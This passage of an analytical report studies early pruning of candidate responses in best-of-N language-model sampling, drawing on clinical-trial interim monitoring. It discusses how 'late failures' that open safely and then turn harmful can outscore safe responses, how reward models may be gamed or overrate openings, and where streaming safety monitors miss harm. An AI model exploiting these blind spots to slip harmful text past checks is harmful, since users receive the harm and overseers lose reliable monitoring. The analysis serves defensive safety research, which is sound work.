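P(cutting the best response) ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−Δ²/4σ²)

N is the number of responses, σ measures the random noise in their scores, and Δ is the smallest gap between the expected early score of the best response and that of any other. Pruning can discard the best response only if at least one other response has a higher early score. The exponential term limits the chance of this for each of the other N − 1 responses, and adding these limits gives the bound.

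The bound is below 5% only if the gap Δ is more than about 4.8 times the noise with 16 responses, or about 6.3 times with 1,000. If the gap only equals the noise, the formula gives 11.7 for 16 responses, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. A larger set of responses is also more likely to include a close rival, which makes Δ smaller. The bound therefore helps little when a system starts with thousands of responses, although the real risk may be much lower.

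The researchers describe the risk as falling exponentially as more tokens are generated. The formula doesn't contain the number of tokens, t, so the claim needs a further condition. In the random-walk model, it holds if the best response gains a steady advantage with every token. The gap then grows in proportion to t and the noise in proportion to √t, so Δ²/σ² grows in proportion to t. A response that starts badly and ends well doesn't gain a steady advantage.

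The proof also assumes that expected early scores rank responses in the same order as expected final scores, which excludes the problem of late failures. In the invented pruning run described earlier, the late failure had an early score of 2.7, while the safe answer with a clumsy start had 0.9. If the safe answer would have finished with the higher score, the early scores rank the two in the wrong order and the gap is −1.8.

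Using the formula anyway would be misleading, because it squares the gap and so loses the minus sign. With noise of 0.3, the exponential term would give the late failure about a 1 in 8,000 chance of outranking the safe answer, when in fact it would almost always do so. The proof also assumes independent noise and a fixed time for the check.

When the assumptions hold, the bound helps keep the best response available for the final choice, but it doesn't limit how many responses that fail late also remain.

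### Reward models can learn most of their ranking from openings

Evidence from reward-model training supports early scoring but also raises a doubt about final scores. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of responses with the later part of each removed. They tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

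With one widely used dataset, training on full responses gave 75.85% accuracy. Training on only the first 40% of each response gave 76.35%. The two totals are almost the same, but the results for different kinds of question changed a good deal:

| RewardBench category | Trained on full responses | Trained on first 40% | Trained on first 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7% | 70.4% | 59.8% |
| Difficult chat | 70.4% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
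| Safety | 82.2% | 79.5% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning | 70.4% | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| Total | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |

When the reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response, its total score stayed level because a large gain in reasoning offset a loss in chat. Safety accuracy hardly changed, even with only the first 25%. Two other datasets gave mixed results. In one, safety accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.5% with the first 40% but fell to 67.6% with the first 25%. In the other, it fell from 67.3% to 64.4% with the first 40% and to 60.8% with the first 25%.

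The researchers repeated the experiment with responses written and rated by people, to test whether the pattern came from using text written by language models, which generate from left to right. Total accuracy was 70.1% with full responses, 69.9% with the first 40% and 67.1% with the first 25%, so the pattern also appears in human-written text.

This supports early scoring because much of the information needed to rank ordinary responses seems to be near the start. It is less reassuring about late failures, because a good result on the benchmark's safety questions doesn't show that a reward model will detect harm that follows a safe opening. A model trained on responses without their endings can do about as well on those questions, probably because safe and harmful responses in such tests often differ from the first sentence onward. Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on shortened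 responses may improve benchmark results while moving models further from human values.

The experiment shows that reward models trained on full responses could reach similar benchmark accuracy while giving endings little weight, though it doesn't show that they ignore endings. This possibility makes correlations between early and final scores harder to interpret. A reward model that used only the first 50 tokens would give a response the same score at token 50 and at the end. Its early and final scores would correlate perfectly, and neither would reflect harm that began at token 300. A high correlation can therefore mean that openings predict endings well, or that the final score mostly reflects the opening. To tell which, researchers would need an independent judgment of harm in the finished responses, as Liao and colleagues used known answers to check mathematical reasoning.

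## What the statistics of interim stopping say about when to cut

A clinical trial may run for years, and a monitoring board usually examines the data several times before the end. The board can stop the trial early if the drug clearly works, so that patients on the placebo get it too, or if it clearly doesn't, which saves money and spares patients a useless treatment. Statisticians have worked out how these interim looks change the chance of a mistake. Some of their results apply to early pruning, but a pruning look differs from most trial looks in both the decisions it allows and what it measures.

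### Why repeated looks inflate error

Suppose a drug does nothing. A single test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding an effect. Researchers who also test halfway through, and stop if that result is significant, have two chances to be fooled, and their false-positive rate rises to 8.3%. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture notes, gives the rates for larger numbers of equally spaced looks:

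| Looks at the 5% level | False positives | False positives if looks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

The last column assumes that every look uses new patients, which for five looks gives 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In a real trial, each look includes all the data from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree and the extra looks add less to the error rate. The correlation between two looks is the square root of the ratio of their sample sizes, smaller to larger. For the fourth and fifth of five equally spaced looks, it is √(4/5), or 0.89. If two looks came after 10 and 10,000 patients, their results would be almost independent, and the error rate would be close to the 9.8% in the last column.

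The same reasoning applies to the spacing of looks in Speculative Rejection. With a rejection rate of α, responses are 1/(1 − α) times as long at each look as at the one before (ignoring any that finish). If scores follow a random walk, the correlation between scores at neighbouring looks is √(1 − α). This is 0.71 when the system cuts half the responses each time. It is 0.95 when the system cuts a tenth, so twenty looks at that rate are far from independent.

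### Boundaries and spending functions

The usual remedy for an inflated false-positive rate is a stricter threshold at each look. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks would keep the overall rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. In 1977 Stuart Pocock built a general method on the same idea, with one threshold for all looks. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very strict and loosens as data accumulate.

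The thresholds below are for five looks and a total error of 5%. They are z-scores, which measure how many standard errors a result lies from no effect. The threshold for a single test at the 5% level is 1.96.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's method, which he later recommended against, makes it easier to stop early but makes the final test harder to pass. In one example in the University of Washington notes, a trial needs 165 patients in each group with no interim looks, 168 with four O'Brien–Fleming looks, and 195 with four Pocock looks.

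Both methods assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but real trials often don't keep to such a schedule. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe this problem in a trial of the heart drug propranolol. The monitoring board had planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds and stopped the trial at the sixth, when the z-score was 2.82 and the threshold 2.23. But the board had met on calendar dates, and the number of deaths between meetings varied. Critics also asked what would have happened if it had called an extra meeting.

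The answer that Lan and DeMets had developed was the spending function. It treats the total error as a budget and fixes how much of it researchers may have spent by any point in the trial. That point is the information fraction, t, which runs from 0 to 1. For a comparison of averages, t is the number of patients measured so far divided by the planned total. Two spending functions imitate the older methods. For a total of 5%, they are:

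O'Brien–Fleming type: error spent by t = 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96/√t)]

Pocock type: error spent by t = 0.05 × ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and e is about 2.718. At a quarter of the information, √t is 0.5, so the first formula uses 1.96/0.5, or 3.92. The chance of exceeding 3.92 is about 0.0044%, and doubling it gives 0.009%. In the second formula, the Pocock type, the logarithm of 1 + 1.718 × 0.25 is 0.357, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 1.8%, about 200 times as much of the budget as the first formula has spent. Penn State's course page *Alpha Spending Function approach* adds a compromise that spends the budget at a constant rate.

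| Information so far | O'Brien–Fleming type | Straight line | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.009% | 1.25% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.56% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 3.75% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Published O'Brien–Fleming figures can be even smaller, because many trials split the 5% into 2.5% for benefit and 2.5% for harm and apply the formula to each half. At a quarter of the information, that version spends only about 0.0015% in total.

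A spending function allows irregular looks as long as their timing doesn't depend on the results. Speculative Rejection comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because memory determines the timing of its looks. The information fraction is harder to transfer, because a trial has a planned size but nobody knows how long a response will be until it ends. At 60 tokens, a short refusal may be complete while a detailed answer is only 6% written. DeMets and Lan allow researchers to estimate the total, but a single estimate for all the responses to one request could be badly wrong for many of them.

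### Which mistake a look can add

The 14% figure applies to looks that can end a trial by declaring success, so it does not show that five pruning looks nearly triple the chance of accepting a harmful response. Trial statisticians call a false declaration of success a type I error and a missed success a type II error. If the starting assumption is that a response is bad, a wrongful pass corresponds to a type I error and a wrongful cut to a type II error.

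A pruning look can't accept a response, since every response that survives still has to be finished and given a final score. Extra looks therefore give both harmful and good responses more chances to be cut, but give harmful ones no extra chance to be accepted. The medical equivalent is stopping for futility, which means ending a trial because the treatment seems unlikely to succeed. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, note that futility stopping slightly lowers the type I error rate, because some trials that stop would have gone on to a false success.

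The comparison with trials holds for each response separately but not for the system's final output. A trial compares a treatment with a fixed standard and can end with no treatment approved, but best-of-N always returns its highest-scoring response, however low the score. If pruning removes a safe response that would have won, the system returns another response, which may be harmful. A system that refused to answer when no final score reached a minimum would be closer to a trial.

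The usual kind of spending function, for type I error, applies when a look can accept something for good. For example, a system might check the first part of a response and, if that part looks safe, let the rest through unchecked. Suppose the developer wants to accept no more than 5% of harmful responses in total. At a quarter of the length, an O'Brien–Fleming rule would allow the system to accept about 9 of every 100,000 harmful responses, and a Pocock rule about 1,800. The O'Brien–Fleming rule would require evidence of safety 3.75 standard errors above the level expected of a harmful response, and the Pocock rule 2.10. Early passes would be rare under O'Brien–Fleming, so most responses would go through further checks.

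Another case is streaming, in which a user reads the text while the model is still writing it, so any harmful passage the monitor misses reaches the user. The chance of at least one miss grows with the number of harmful passages. Each look is also a chance to stop a harmless response by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at each of 300 tokens, and independent errors, about 26% of harmless responses would be stopped. The errors aren't really independent, since neighbouring looks share almost all of their text, but more looks still raise the chance of a false alarm.

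Developers of these monitors limit false alarms without using spending functions. The monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reads a response one token at a time, and in most of its tests counts the response as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row. *SentGuard* (2026) checks far less often, after each sentence. On five sets of test requests, it saved between 64 and 451 tokens on average by stopping unsafe responses early. Less frequent checks give fewer false alarms but let more text accumulate between checks.

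### A budget for wrongful cuts

When an interim look can only cut, the error budget should cover type II error. This is called beta spending, because beta is the type II error rate. The formulas have the same form as before, but trials usually allow a beta of 10% to 20%, compared with 2.5% or 5% for false positives. The O'Brien–Fleming type is less cautious early on when the total is larger. By a quarter of the way through, it has spent less than one five-hundredth of a 5% total, but about a twentieth of a 20% total.

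Ortega‐Villa and colleagues show that spending type II error more aggressively at early looks requires a larger trial. They compare rules for a trial with four looks and a total type II error of 15%. The most cautious rule stops at the first look only if the z-score is −1.06 or lower, meaning the treatment is doing noticeably worse than the control. The most aggressive rule stops even at a z-score of 0.28, a slight trend in the treatment's favour, and needs about 34% more patients to keep the same total error. For pruning, the equivalent would be to start more candidates to make up for the good ones lost.

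A common alternative to beta spending is to estimate how likely the trial is to succeed from its current position. The chance is:

Φ([b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96] / √(1 − t))

In this formula, b is what the data so far contribute to the final z-score (the current z-score times √t), and θ is the final z-score researchers expect. The result depends heavily on whether researchers base θ on the effect they assumed when planning the trial or project the current trend to the end.

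Projecting the trend to decide when to stop a trial can raise the chance of missing a real effect. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues consider a trial that has a 10% chance of missing a real effect if nobody looks early. If researchers look six times and stop whenever the projected chance of success falls below 20%, the chance of a miss rises to 30.6%. If they base the projection on the planned effect instead, the chance of a miss can't exceed 12.5%, however often they look.

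One lung cancer trial, LUME-Lung 2, stopped early under a rule of this kind. With 48.5% of the planned information collected, the trial had an estimated 10% chance of success if the current trend continued, and the board recommended ending enrolment. The estimate would have been 62% if it had assumed the effect used in planning the trial. When researchers analysed the data more than a year later, the drug showed a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435). The interim analysis had used the treating investigators' judgments of whether the cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central panel's. Chance and differences between the two groups of patients may also have contributed to the change in results.

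An ordinary reward model rates the text so far as if it were complete, so its early score is similar to a projection of the trend. When a system ranks responses of the same length and cuts a fixed fraction, the choice of projection doesn't affect which ones it cuts, because adding the same expected gain to each score leaves the order unchanged. The choice does matter when the system uses a fixed cutoff or ranks finished responses against unfinished ones.

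Ortega‐Villa and colleagues also describe a method that needs no projection. It stops a trial if, among trials that only just succeed, 2.5% or fewer would have interim results as bad as the current one's. With six interim looks, this raises the chance of missing a real effect only from 10% to 11.2%. A developer could similarly measure how low early scores tend to go among finished responses that were barely acceptable, and cut only responses that score below that level. This would limit wrongful cuts, but a response that scores well early but fails late would still survive.

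### One thousand candidates, half of them cut

To see how much the timing of the first look matters, suppose a system starts 1,000 responses and cuts the lower-scoring half at that look. Assume that final scores are normally distributed and that their correlation with early scores is the square root of the fraction of the response generated by then, as in the random-walk model of *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*.

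The best of 1,000 final scores is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. At a quarter of the length, the correlation between early and final scores is 0.5, so the response that will finish with the best score has an expected early score 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. Its actual early score varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87. The system cuts the response if its early score is below the median, which is 1.62/0.87 ≈ 1.87 of these standard deviations below the expected score. The chance of that is about 3%. At a sixteenth of the length, the correlation is only 0.25, and the same calculation gives about 20%.

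The table adds a later look and a harsher cut. The percentages allow for variation in the winner's final score.

| First look | Best response lost if half are cut | Best response lost if 90% are cut |
|---|---|---|
| At one sixteenth of the length | 20% | 69% |
| At a quarter | 3% | 35% |
| At half | 0.1% | 9% |

A developer could also choose an acceptable chance of losing the best response, then work out how many responses to cut. If that chance is 5%, the system could cut about 57% of the responses at a quarter of the full length, but only about a fifth of them at a sixteenth.

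These percentages overstate the practical loss, because the system doesn't need the single best response. The second-best of 1,000 scores on average only about 0.3 standard deviations lower. Cutting half the responses at random would lower the winner's expected score by only about 0.2 standard deviations, from 3.24 to 3.04. Cutting half based on their scores at a sixteenth of the length lowers it by less than 0.1 under this model, and saves nearly half of all the tokens. That is a reasonable trade on an ordinary request with many good answers.

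*Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines* argues that wrongly continuing a weak treatment is a less serious error than wrongly abandoning an effective one, and sets its interim thresholds accordingly. Wrongly discarding a good response matters less than abandoning an effective drug, because the drug may have no substitute, while a good response among 1,000 usually has several.

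The argument is weaker when good responses are rare. Suppose a model has been manipulated into answering a harmful request, and only 3 of its 1,000 responses are safe. If early scores carried no information about which responses were safe, cutting half would remove all three about one time in eight. With 30 safe responses, the chance of losing them all would be about one in a billion. The number of acceptable responses therefore matters more than the number of candidates, and a developer who knows only that N is large can't tell how serious a wrongful cut would be.

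### Looking early at a different outcome

All of these calculations assume that an interim look measures part of the final outcome. In a trial that compares death rates, the final count is the deaths at the first look plus any that come later. Because the result is a sum of this kind, the correlation between looks has a simple form, and a spending function can limit the total error.

Safety doesn't add up in this way, because a late failure is harmful however many harmless tokens come before it. A score taken before the harm starts measures only the safety of the opening, which may or may not predict whether the full response is safe. No spending function can correct for this, because spending functions limit errors that arise by chance from incomplete data, and a late failure can have a high early score without any chance error.

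In medical research, a surrogate is an early or convenient measure used in place of the real outcome. The best-known warning about surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with a higher risk of death, and regulators had approved several drugs because they suppressed the irregular beats. CAST tested whether suppressing them saved lives. According to the University of Washington notes, the researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and enrolled only those whose heartbeat improved, so every patient on a drug had done well on the surrogate before the trial began. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a medical review, reports that the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were 2.5 times as likely to die as the 743 on placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die of an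 irregular heartbeat. The trial ended early, after patients had been followed for an average of ten months. CAST shows that a surrogate can improve while the real outcome gets worse, but not how often this happens, and the review warns against applying the trial's results to patients unlike those it enrolled.

A surrogate can still be useful for deciding what to drop. STAMPEDE, a large prostate cancer trial, compared several treatments at once and stopped recruiting to the weaker ones along the way, which makes it the closest medical parallel to pruning. Its interim looks measured failure-free survival, meaning the time until the cancer worsened or the patient died of it. The final test measured overall survival. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* sets out the original plan:

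| Stage | Outcome | Chance of continuing with an ineffective treatment | Chance of continuing with an effective treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure-free survival | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | Failure-free survival | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | Failure-free survival | 10% | 95% |
| 4 (final test) | Overall survival | 2.5% | 90% |

The percentages describe each stage separately. For the final test, "continuing" means accepting the treatment as effective. The first look removes only treatments that are doing no better than the control, and the standard rises as the data accumulate.

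*Celecoxib plus hormone therapy versus hormone therapy alone for hormone-sensitive prostate cancer*, a report of results from STAMPEDE, explains that a treatment with no advantage in failure-free survival is unlikely to have one in overall survival. It doesn't assume that an advantage in failure-free survival will lead to one in overall survival. *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial* adds that the interim outcome should occur earlier and more often than the final one, and should be on the causal path to it.

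Early pruning can rest on the same one-sided assumption. If responses that open badly nearly always end badly, cutting them is sound, even if some that open well also end badly. The evidence from mathematics partly supports this assumption, although about 40% of the reasoning chains with a wrong first step still ended correctly. The assumption gives no reason to trust the responses that remain after pruning. STAMPEDE didn't depend on such trust either, because each treatment that remained still had to pass a test on patient survival.

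The reward model's final score in best-of-N is also a surrogate, and it may give too much weight to the opening, as the early score does. The equivalent of STAMPEDE's last stage would be a separate check for harm in the finished text, by people or by a model trained to do it.

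## What selection does to the responses that survive

A response can survive pruning because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it. Survivors are therefore usually better than the responses the system cut, but not by as much as their early scores suggest. Whether they are also more likely to be harmful depends on which kinds of response the reward model overrates.

### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

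Suppose each early score is the sum of a response's real quality and an independent random error:

early score = quality + error

If the two parts vary equally, half the variance in scores is noise. A response that scores 2 points above average then owes, on average, 1 point to quality and 1 point to luck. When both parts are normally distributed, the general rule is:

average real lead = lead in score × (variance of quality ÷ variance of scores)

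If the reward model could score the same text again with a fresh error, the second score would on average be only 1 point above the mean, because the lucky error in the first score would not carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The top scorer has the most luck to lose. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected highest of n normally distributed values, in standard deviations above the average:

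expected highest value = (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 1,000 responses, this gives the 3.24 used earlier. If half the variance is noise, the top scorer is really only 1.62 better than average, in the same units.

| Responses | Top scorer's lead in early score | Its average real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.93 |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, connect this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. The overestimate grows with the number of bidders or responses. In the table, the winner's real lead grows too, so the winner among 10,000 responses is more overrated than the winner among ten but is still the better response.

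For stronger selection to lower quality, the very highest scores must belong to worse responses than the scores just below them. Suppose that 40% of the responses in the lower half of the scores are good, and 90% of those in the upper half, except in the top 1%, where only 50% are good. The chance that best-of-N returns a good response is then:

| N | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
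| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

With ten responses, the winner usually comes from the large group in which 90% are good. With 1,000, it almost always comes from the top 1%. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which seems too broad. If the top 0.01% of scores in this example all belonged to good responses, the chance that the winner is good would rise again once N reached the tens of thousands. Their method for finding the best N also needs a sample of responses whose true quality is known. To detect late failures, someone has to read those responses to the end.

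### Trials that stopped at a random high

Clinical trials provide some of the best evidence on how large such overestimates can be. When a trial stops early because a treatment seems to work, chance may have pushed the result above its true value at that moment, which *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) calls a random high. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that did not. It measured relative risk, the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it.

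On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in bad outcomes, the stopped trials would typically show a 43% reduction. The same group later summarised this as an overestimate of about 30%. The large gaps occurred in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for the number of events.

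The true effect is unknown in real trials, so Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and set the true effect themselves. About 4.7% of the trials crossed the threshold for stopping early. In those trials, the median observed risk reduction was 54.8%, while the median true reduction was 38.6%.

| Simulated trials that showed a significant benefit | Median overestimate of the reduction in risk |
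|---|---|
| Typical trials that stopped early | 14.9 percentage points |
| The same kind of trial, run to its planned end | 5.3 |
| Very large trials that stopped early | 2.3 |

Fewer than 1% of the trials that stopped early were testing a harmful treatment, so their estimates usually had the right direction but the wrong size. The overestimate rose to 23.9 points when Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer treatments work. By analogy, early scores should be most inflated when they are based on little text and few of the responses are good.

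Several statisticians disputed Bassler and colleagues' conclusion in letters to *JAMA* (July 2010). Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes wrote that estimates from trials stopped early have "negligible bias", because bias is a property of a procedure and not of a subset of its results. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor compared the study to a trial that moves patients into the treatment group after seeing that they did well. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming accepted a "modest upward bias" but said that existing methods could correct it. In their reply, Gordon Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori pointed out that the stopped trials still overstated the benefit compared with the average of all the trials, including the stopped ones, with a ratio of 0.85.

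Much of this dispute is about which trials to count. Walter, Guyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, calculated that the bias over all trials with a stopping rule is usually less than 10% of the true benefit, but that results from the trials that actually stop can be quite misleading. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, found that the trials that continue have the opposite bias, so leaving out the stopped trials makes a treatment look worse than it is. Including every trial gives an unbiased average.

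The same arithmetic applies to pruning. If half the variance in early scores is noise and the system cuts the lower half of the responses, the survivors' early scores average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, but their real lead is 0.40. The cut responses' scores are too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel over the whole batch, as Goodman and his co-authors would expect. But users only see survivors, so the bias among survivors is what matters for safety.

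Stopping a clinical trial for futility is the closer parallel, because pruning can only discard responses. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020), trials that stop for futility tend to underestimate the treatment's effect, and trials that pass a futility check overestimate it somewhat. The overall bias is often small because few trials stop, but pruning discards a far larger share of responses. If half the variance in reward scores is noise, cutting the lowest-scoring 10% of responses exaggerates the survivors' lead over the average response by about 0.10 standard deviations. Cutting half exaggerates it by about 0.40, and cutting 90% by about 0.88.

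Researchers publish the inflated result of a stopped trial, whereas a surviving response receives another score when it is finished. If the error in that final score were independent of the error in the early one, the exaggeration would disappear before the system chose a winner. In Speculative Rejection, however, the same reward model scores the opening again as part of the finished response. If it overrated a solemn warning the first time, it may well do so again.

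### Losing a lead without getting worse

Regression to the mean comes from errors in the score, so it doesn't imply that the text after the scoring point is worse than the text before it.

In the random-walk model from earlier, a response can lose standing without declining, because the other responses' scores spread out. Each response has four quarters, and each quarter adds an independent amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. A response that is 2 points ahead of the average after the first quarter is expected to finish 2 points ahead, because the other three quarters add nothing on average. But final scores have a standard deviation of 2 points (√4), so the same lead equals two standard deviations after the first quarter and only one at the end.

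A real decline requires drift, meaning a predictable change after the early score is taken. If the quality of the first quarter of a response has a correlation of −0.3 with the quality of the rest, each point of early lead is followed, on average, by a loss of about half a point later.

| Assumption | Expected final lead of a response 2 points ahead at the look |
|---|---|
| Later text is independent of the opening, and the score has no error | 2.00 |
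| Later text is independent, but half the variance in early scores is error | 1.00 |
| Good openings tend to precede worse text (correlation −0.3) | 0.96 |
| Good openings tend to precede better text (correlation 0.3) | 3.04 |

The second and third rows end with almost the same result for different reasons. In the second, the reward model overrated the opening. In the third, it rated the opening correctly, but the response then got worse, making it a late failure. A developer who sees only that survivors lose half their lead can't tell which has happened. An independent judgment of the openings alone would help, because it would be lower than the early scores in the second case and match them in the third.

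### When the early score is a true forecast

A value function is meant to include any drift in its score. Let V be the ideal early score for safety, the probability that a response with a given opening ends safely. It depends on which language model will write the rest, and it has to equal the average of its own possible next values:

V now = sum over possible next tokens of (chance of the token × V after that token)

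Suppose V is 0.95 after a warning. The next sentence has an 80% chance of offering safe advice, which would raise V to 0.99, and a 20% chance of introducing a "hypothetical" example, which would lower V to 0.79. The average is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.95. V can change a lot during a single response, but its expected change, given the text so far, is always zero. If V were expected to fall on average, it should already have been lower. A sequence with this property is a martingale.

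Pruning preserves this property because the cut depends only on text that already exists, V already takes that text into account, and the system writes each response independently. If the survivors' values average 0.95, then on average 95% of them will end safely. The highest value among 1,000 responses is also accurate on average, so a true value function has no winner's curse, because its values are already adjusted for luck. In the first example, halving every response's lead in score would turn the scores into forecasts, and the top score would be 1.62 instead of 3.24.

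A systematic fall among survivors is therefore evidence that the scorer is miscalibrated. Suppose the scorer gives 1,000 survivors an average 95% chance of ending safely, but only 900 do. Random variation would move the result by about 0.7 percentage points, so a shortfall of 5 points is far too large for it to explain. This test doesn't work on the raw scores of an ordinary reward model, because they aren't probabilities. The developer would first have to record how often past responses with a given early score ended safely, and use that frequency as the forecast.

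Scorers in mathematics often fail such a test. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of process reward models with how often language models reached the right answer when they continued the same partial solutions many times. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average gap between predicted and actual success was 11 percentage points on a standard set of competition problems and 51 points on the harder AIME contest, where nearly all the error was overestimation. Retraining the scorer's final layer on the measured success rates cut the AIME gap to 7 points.

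Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error of an early score into two parts:

score − V for the model in use = (score − V for the model used in training) + (V for the model used in training − V for the model in use)

The first part is ordinary scoring error. The second appears when one language model wrote the continuations in the training data and another writes the responses being scored. When a weaker model continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average. The same could happen with safety. Suppose that after a certain warning, the model used in training ended safely 99% of the time, while a model fine-tuned on harmful data does so 70% of the time. A scorer that had learned the first figure exactly would overestimate the second model's rate by 29 percentage points.

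Park and colleagues note that miscalibration doesn't change the ranking of responses if it keeps their scores in the same order, so a system that cuts a fixed fraction would still cut the same ones. But an error that is larger for some openings than for others can change the order. For example, a reward model that overrates formal disclaimers would move responses that open with one and become unsafe later above safe responses that open without one.

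If V is the true probability that a response ends safely, cutting the responses with the lowest V can't raise the expected proportion of survivors that are harmful. The average V of a group is the proportion of it expected to end safely, and the survivors' average is at least as high as the whole batch's. This guarantee doesn't hold for a scorer that predicts helpfulness, or a mixture of helpfulness and safety.

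### Three types of response

A simple model shows when pruning raises harm and when it only changes the kind of harm that remains. Let s, l and e be the proportions of responses that are safe throughout, late failures and early failures, so that s + l + e = 1. Let pₛ, pₗ and pₑ be the chances that each type passes the look. The proportion of all responses that survive is:

survivors = s·pₛ + l·pₗ + e·pₑ

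Harmful responses pass at an average rate of:

pₕ = (l·pₗ + e·pₑ) / (l + e)

Before pruning, there are (l + e)/s harmful responses for every safe one. Pruning multiplies this ratio by pₕ/pₛ, giving (l + e)·pₕ / (s·pₛ). The total share of harmful responses therefore falls if and only if safe responses pass more often than harmful ones do on average (pₛ > pₕ).

Pruning multiplies the ratio of late to early failures by pₗ/pₑ, the ratio of their pass rates. Late failures therefore become a larger share of the remaining failures if they pass more often than early ones. They become a larger share of all remaining responses only if they pass more often than the average response.

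In two invented cases, 40% of responses are harmful before pruning. In the first, 60% of responses are safe, 5% fail late and 35% fail early, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. In the second, the proportions, in the same order, are 60%, 30% and 10%, with pass rates of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Case 1 before | Case 1 after | Case 2 before | Case 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 60% | 87.1% | 60% | 46.2% |
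| Late failures | 5% | 7.3% | 30% | 51.9% |
| Early failures | 35% | 5.6% | 10% | 1.9% |
| All harmful responses | 40% | 12.9% | 40% | 53.8% |
| Late failures as a share of all failures | 12.5% | 56.3% | 75% | 96.4% |

In case 1, late failures start as well as safe responses and pass just as often. Pruning removes most of the harm, and late failures make up a larger share of what remains. Their share of all survivors can't rise much under these conditions. Even if pruning removed every early failure, late failures would make up 5 of every 65 survivors, or 7.7%.

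In case 2, pruning makes the output more dangerous because harmful responses pass at an average rate of 0.7 and safe ones at only 0.4. This requires the openings of late failures to score higher than those of safe responses. If the two passed at the same rate, and early failures passed less often, the harmful share of the output would fall. Higher scores for late failures are conceivable if the reward model gives high scores to long, formal warnings and many safe responses get straight to the point. But nobody seems to have measured these pass rates for a real reward model.

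A true forecast of safety could produce case 1 but not case 2. If the safe and late responses in case 1 had identical openings, they would all score 60/65, or about 0.92, and the system could not separate them by score. In case 2, a true forecast would reflect how often the favoured openings end badly, so those openings would no longer rank first.

The mix of responses also matters because many systems cut a fixed fraction. In case 1, 35% of all responses are early failures and 38% are cut, so most of the cuts can fall on early failures. In case 2, only 10% are early failures but 48% are cut. For every 100 responses, at least 38 of the cuts must therefore come from the other two types, and more of them fall on whichever type has the lower-scoring openings. A rejection rate that works well on a model with many early failures could thus do harm on a better-trained model with few.

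Further looks have the same effect if they come before the harm begins. If the pass rates in case 2 applied at two such looks, the harmful proportion would rise to 72%. That figure is probably too high, because scores at neighbouring looks are correlated, so a safe response that has passed once is more likely to pass again.

### What the final score can undo

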